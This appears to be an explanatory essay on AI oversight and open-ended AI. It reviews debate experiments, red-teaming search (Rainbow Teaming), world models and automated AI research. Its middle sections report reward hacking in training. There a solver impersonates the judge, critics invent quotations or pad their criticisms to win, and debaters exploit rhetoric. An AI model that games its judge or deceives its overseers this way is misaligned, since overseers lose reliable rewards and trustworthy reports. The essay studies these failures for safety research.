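Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When two copies of the same model debated, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating. But when judges heard from a single adviser, they got the answer wrong more often if the adviser was more persuasive. The strongest debaters used more and longer verified quotations. This suggests that skill helps more when defending the correct answer because a skilled debater can find the line in the story that settles the question, and there is usually no such line for the wrong answer.

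Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further by training models to win debates on the same kind of hidden text. They also trained the judge to be better calibrated, which addresses gullibility. The judge's accuracy still rose as the debaters improved.

### What hiding the text can show

The judges in these experiments could have answered most of the questions if they had read the story. An expert supervising a superhuman system might read an entire proof and still miss an error. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may differ from their judges in reasoning ability as well as in access to information. Their experiment therefore shows that debate can reveal evidence hidden from the judge, but this addresses only part of the problem of supervising a superhuman system.

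Checked quotations also made the task easier. Without them, model judges were less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Accuracy was higher with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, so in this test the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. More rounds of debate didn't help the model judges, and people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues didn't test mathematics or science, which have their own forms of checkable evidence, such as calculations and experimental data.

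The debaters were also models that their developers had trained to be honest, and they often conceded when defending a wrong answer. A deceptive model might defend wrong answers more effectively.

Hughes and colleagues say that people should understand what an open-ended system makes. A judge can reach a correct verdict without that understanding. The person who judged the question about Teena picked the right answer but still knew little about the story.

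### Tests without a hidden text

Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Debate worked better than a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. It also worked better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results of this comparison were mixed on other tasks. The benefit in the Khan experiment may therefore have come largely from the debaters having access to a story that the judge couldn't read.

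*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studied cases in which the judge could see everything but was worse at the task. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. On the puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve about 63% alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve about 13%.

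Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, compared with having a proposer defend its own answer, and made no difference in the other two. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of it came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals brought no measurable improvement. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong answers, and the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that debate can help with a gap in ability when the judge can still check the criticism.

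*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with people than the 88% in the Khan experiment. Its five experiments had 507 participants. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and the debaters had no private text to quote from. Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, raising people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that is not much better than chance. A single adviser brought no improvement.

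Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Pooling verdicts had also raised accuracy in the Khan experiment's debates, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Results with model judges were less consistent. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

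People are also vulnerable to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the experimenters had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early point meant to bias how people read the rest. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Liu and colleagues had selected rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But training a system on human verdicts would reward it for finding and using these techniques.

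### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker AI judge that didn't know the answers. Training of this kind often leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

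A model training alone soon did this. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution, and the same model learned both roles. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the experimenters rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

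The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, although the judge had the text and could have checked them. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

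Kenton and colleagues argue that results elsewhere were weak because most earlier studies tested debate once, without training, and so missed its main benefit. They also discuss a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic increasingly deceived the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already do most of the task before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning artificially. They consider their own set-up more realistic because the model still had much to learn. But the DeepMind experiment covers only mathematics with checkable answers. The team says the most important open question is whether the benefit carries over to tasks without such answers, where oversight matters most.

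### Searching for a model's weaknesses

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which lists Rocktäschel among its twelve authors, introduced a method that looks for flaws throughout a model, whereas debate exposes flaws in one answer at a time. The method uses quality-diversity search, a form of evolutionary search that keeps the best solution found of each kind instead of one overall winner. Developers who want to repair a model need to know about many different mistakes, and a search for a single winner might keep returning variations on the same one.

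The paper's question-answering application searches for trivia questions that a particular model, the target, gets wrong. The program stores questions in an archive, a grid that sorts them by topic, question word (such as "who" or "when") and length. Each cell holds the best question found so far for its combination.

Suppose one cell contains a short "who" question about music. The program selects this question and a second cell, such as the one for long "when" questions about sport. A language model rewrites the question to fit the second cell, and the target tries to answer it. If that cell already holds a question, the program keeps whichever of the two is better at making the target fail. It then repeats the process with another question from the archive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the design as based on MAP-Elites, an earlier quality-diversity algorithm.

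Samvelyan and colleagues compared this method with writing every question from scratch. Reusing the archive produced more effective and more varied questions, and filled 97% of the grid. This supports one part of Rocktäschel's argument, that a search achieves more when it can build on its earlier results.

The grid also limits what the search can find. People choose its categories beforehand, so a search organised by topic, question word and length is not directed towards, for example, questions based on a false assumption. Once nearly every cell is full, the program can mostly only replace questions with better ones of the same kind. Against a target that never changes, the search is therefore open-ended for a limited time at most. Retraining the target can restart the search, because old questions stop working. The program also needs a way to tell when the target is wrong. This is fairly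 easy for trivia, but for a new proof or drug it raises the problem of oversight again.

The method's main application is safety, where it found many weaknesses in the language models of the time. *Rainbow Teaming* reports that retraining models on these findings made them more robust without reducing their general performance.

Researchers have since used quality-diversity search to improve debaters as well. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves instructions for winning debates about a hidden text. Several of the listed instructions tell the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic, a tactic that requires no evidence. In its 2026 debate experiment, DeepMind made an AI adversary part of training. In preliminary trials, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement over having no critic, which suggests that an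 automated tester has to improve along with the model it tests.

Rocktäschel and Clune both hope to use this kind of testing to make AI safer, but Recursive does not appear to have published results from such tests on its own systems. If those systems improve themselves, the company will have to repeat the tests after each change.

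## Systems that improve themselves or generate their own training worlds

Rainbow Teaming looks for questions that a language model gets wrong. Some of Rocktäschel's earlier research applied a similar idea to game-playing agents by looking for the levels they would learn the most from. He later worked on AI that generates whole worlds and on prompts that evolve. His company now has a system that runs AI experiments.

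### Levels at the edge of an agent's ability

Many simulated games can generate endless levels, but most of these levels teach an agent little because they are too easy or hopelessly hard. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel had agents return to the levels with the most left to learn. As they play, these agents keep predicting how much reward is still to come, and the method scores each level by the average size of the errors in these predictions. Mastered levels and hopeless ones both score low because the agent predicts their outcomes accurately. Levels score high when the agent sometimes succeeds but can't yet predict when it will.

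The program ranks the levels by score and picks each with a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). With three levels and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the program picks the top level 55% of the time and the others 27% and 18%. With a smaller β, it picks the top level more often. The program also sometimes picks levels the agent hasn't played for a while, because their scores may be out of date.

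The agents moved on to harder levels as they improved, even though nobody had labelled the levels by difficulty. On Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, combining the method with the best earlier technique raised scores on unseen levels by more than 76% over standard training.

This method can only choose among levels that the game's generator produces. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits levels. It looks for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An impossible maze has no regret, since no agent could do better. ACCEL starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms, and makes small changes to promising ones, such as adding a wall. It tests the agent on each edited level and keeps the level if the estimated regret is high.

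Small edits added up to complicated mazes, and agents trained on them could solve much larger mazes than any they had practised on. But every maze still consists of walls, a start and a goal, so these levels, like POET's obstacle courses, eventually stop offering new kinds of challenge.

### Worlds learned from video

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper with Rocktäschel as its last author, removed the need for a hand-built simulator. The model learned to generate playable 2D worlds from about 30,000 hours of internet videos of platform games. The videos didn't record which buttons the players had pressed, so the model also had to learn the possible actions.

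It has three parts. The first, a video tokeniser, compresses each frame into a short series of codes. The second is a network that infers the actions. It compares the frames so far with the next one and labels the change with one of eight action codes. A decoder must then reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and that code, so the network has to use its few codes for the changes that matter most, such as the character jumping or moving right. The third, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next frame's codes from the earlier frames and the action.

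To play, a person supplies a starting image, which can be a sketch, and picks one of the eight actions at each step. The dynamics model then generates the next frame. Genie had a memory of only 16 frames and ran at about one frame per second, too slow for ordinary play.

Bruce and colleagues also used Genie's inferred actions to train an agent. Genie labeled videos of expert play in a game it had not trained on, and the agent learned to imitate the experts from those labels. With as few as 200 examples to match Genie's codes to the game's real controls, the agent did as well as one trained on the true actions.

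In December 2024, Genie 2 generated 3D worlds that stayed consistent for up to a minute. In August 2025, Genie 3 ran in real time at 24 frames per second and kept a world consistent for a few minutes. Rocktäschel had left for Recursive by the time DeepMind announced Genie 4. In October, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it was Google's first real-time world model to generate sound and that only selected testers could use it. Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*.

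Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes the worlds as photorealistic, but Rocktäschel's argument depends less on how real they look than on whether agents can learn things in them that they can use elsewhere. DeepMind reported in November 2025 that its game-playing agent SIMA 2 had improved by practicing on its own in newly generated Genie worlds. This is an early version of the third route in the 2024 paper, in which a world model supplies the tasks.

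A Genie model with fixed training data is not open-ended by the paper's standard. It also doesn't choose which worlds an agent should train in, whereas Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL do. An open-ended trainer would need to generate worlds, choose among them, and detect when the generated physics was wrong, or the agent might learn tricks that work only in the simulation.

### Prompts that rewrite prompts

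*Promptbreeder* (2023), by Fernando, Banarse and colleagues including Rocktäschel, applied evolution to the instructions people give a language model. Each member of its population has task prompts, which guide the model's approach to a problem, and a mutation prompt, which the model follows to rewrite the task prompts.

Suppose the task is school mathematics. The program picks two members and tests each one's task prompts on 100 questions. One gets 70 right and the other 64. The program replaces the loser with a modified copy of the winner. To modify the copy, it might give the model the winner's task prompt ("Work through the problem in steps") and mutation prompt ("Rewrite this as advice to a nervous student"), then store the model's output as the copy's new task prompt.

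Sometimes the model first rewrites the mutation prompt and then uses the new version to change the task prompt. Mutation prompts aren't scored directly, but they spread if the task prompts paired with them win contests. The program can therefore get better at making improvements as well as at the task.

Google's PaLM 2 model solved 83.9% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set with Promptbreeder's best prompts. An earlier automatic method had reached 80.2%. Current models solve nearly all of these problems without special prompts, so the result is now of historical interest.

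The model's weights never changed. The same model answered the questions and wrote the new prompts throughout, and people had written the instruction for rewriting mutation prompts. Promptbreeder could therefore draw out abilities that PaLM 2 already had, but it couldn't add new ones. Wen (2026) makes a relevant distinction in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*: repeated optimisation is recursive improvement only if the gains also make the system better at producing further gains. Wen concludes that systems have achieved this in limited settings, but that studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

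### Recursive's automated researcher

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published on 11 June 2026, describes a system that automates the research cycle for a given goal. It proposes an idea, writes the code and runs an experiment. It then checks whether the result is real or due to chance or a trick that fools the scoring, and uses the findings to choose the next experiment. The system runs many lines of research at once and can combine promising ones.

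Recursive tested it on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

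Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text. The NanoChat score and the NanoGPT time each fell by about 3%. The kernel score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware, so the system closed about 18% of the remaining gap.

Recursive faced strong competition on NanoChat, where dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had been working together. Recursive removed some minor scoring tricks from their best entry before comparing the two, and averaged its performance over ten runs. One of the largest gains in Recursive's entry came from tables in which the model looks up information about short sequences of two or three tokens, which takes less time than computing it.

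In another test, the system started from an unoptimised model and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344, again beating the community's best. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have rediscovered the public techniques independently, because the underlying language models may already have learned them.

In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that Recursive had worked with Nvidia to check the kernels for cheating and that nearly all of them passed. Nvidia knows its own chips, but it is also an investor in Recursive. The written version of the talk gives a separate NanoGPT time of 77.3 seconds on another set of machines, but the official leaderboard timing was still pending.

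Socher said none of this is recursive self-improvement. He reserves that term for an AI that can recognise its own shortcomings and change everything about itself, including its training, in the next version. He called improving a separate small model an "important milestone" on the way.

The company's next result, in October, was Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive says in *Introducing Flint* that the same research system contributed to nearly every part of the model, from the data to the code that runs it. For example, the system shrank the model's output layer further than engineers normally would, then found a way to recover the lost accuracy. Recursive reports that Flint took under four months to build and that, on coding benchmarks, it leads models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters.

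This is a more demanding test than the June benchmarks, because improvements to different parts of a model have to work together. It is less clear how much of the work the AI did. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, gives the AI most of the credit, while Recursive attributes Flint to a "small team of people and agents". For the research system to improve itself, a model like Flint would have to make that system better. Recursive calls Flint its starting point for a research process that improves with each model it produces.

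### Are these records open-ended?

All three June benchmarks had a fixed goal and a clear score, which Recursive gives as a reason for choosing them. That alone doesn't rule out open-endedness under the 2024 definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although its only goal was to win at Go. But AlphaGo played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. A benchmark doesn't get harder, and there is less left to find as the kernel score approaches 1.0.

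The artifacts here are programs, so someone could test whether the system meets the definition by showing engineers its first fifty changes and asking them to predict later ones. Recursive released code from its runs, but its scores measure performance, not surprise.

The results probably meet the learnability condition, since engineers can read the code and reuse its tricks. Their novelty is more doubtful, because according to the written version of Socher's talk, the look-up tables are related to existing techniques, so they may not have originated with the system. So far, the records show that the system is very good at optimising goals people have set, which Rocktäschel regards as insufficient for ASI.

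### Do research agents level off?

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, gives a broader view of how inventive such systems are. The company ran 153 autonomous attempts with 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT task that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access, and each claimed record had to hold up over eight training runs that the agents couldn't tamper with.

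Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days. That closed 81.7% of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps. The next best model closed 53.6%, and most closed less than 30%. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and their results differed because some experimented better. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or wrongly attributed the effects of their own bugs to it, whereas the best retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the task.

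The best run also slowed down. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in its first day, then 284 over more than a week, which is fewer than 40 a day. Some slowing is normal because the easy improvements come first, and people face the same problem.

Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) covers a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who now leads the open-endedness team at DeepMind. She argued that research agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while human experts given more time on the same problems keep improving. In her view, agents are good at varying and combining known methods but weak at conceptual leaps. Fable 5's run fits the first part of this account, although it still found improvements late on.

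Raileanu thinks these systems lack a signal that rewards a promising idea before it proves useful. Early computers, for example, used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals. A search that rewarded only better calculating machines would not have rewarded the development of those tubes. Her temporary solution, which Hughes and colleagues also proposed, is to have a language model judge what people would find interesting.

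Her team has also returned to generating training tasks, this time for research. Its DiscoBench program can produce more than 400 million AI research problems, and in early results, agents trained on more varied problems did better on new ones. ACCEL did something similar with mazes. If the effect holds over longer projects, the levelling off may be partly due to a lack of practice.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports the most recent independent measurement, dated 2 December. Working for the company Scale AI, Yi and Gosai tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks. An agent's score is the percentage it closes of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7%. On tasks about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, no model averaged more than 6.2%. These figures can't be compared directly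 with Prime Intellect's 81.7%, which uses a human record as the target. The 29.7% also doesn't measure how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, because a perfect score may be impossible on some tasks.

### Did training on passive data reach a plateau?

The 2024 paper predicted that scaling up training on passive data would soon plateau, but AI progress as a whole clearly did not. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

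But neither result came from passive data alone. Three months after Hughes and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. Other leading developers soon adopted this training method, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. The Navier–Stokes proof also took a large search by many agents, and a computer checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes that proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Alpöge also guided the approach much of the way.

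Developers therefore moved in the direction the paper recommended and got better results. This doesn't prove that passive training had stopped working, because reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, and better pre-training may have contributed a large share of the gains. A fair test would scale up pre-training alone and see whether the results level off, but developers have little reason to leave out methods that work.

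The proofs also count against a stronger reading of Rocktäschel's argument. People had already posed both problems, and success had a precise definition. Optimising for a fixed goal, with enough search and a reliable checker, produced proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. Open-endedness may matter more for deciding which problems to work on, but these proofs don't test that.

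AI now also speeds up AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI help with writing code. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. METR called the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

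According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), METR's estimate is the main reason the *AI 2027* team now considers 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman AI researcher to arrive. The acceleration again depends on more than passive data, since an AI that writes code can run it, see what fails and try again. But the estimate measures how fast Anthropic's models improved, and faster progress could come from AI carrying out human ideas more quickly as well as from AI having new ideas.
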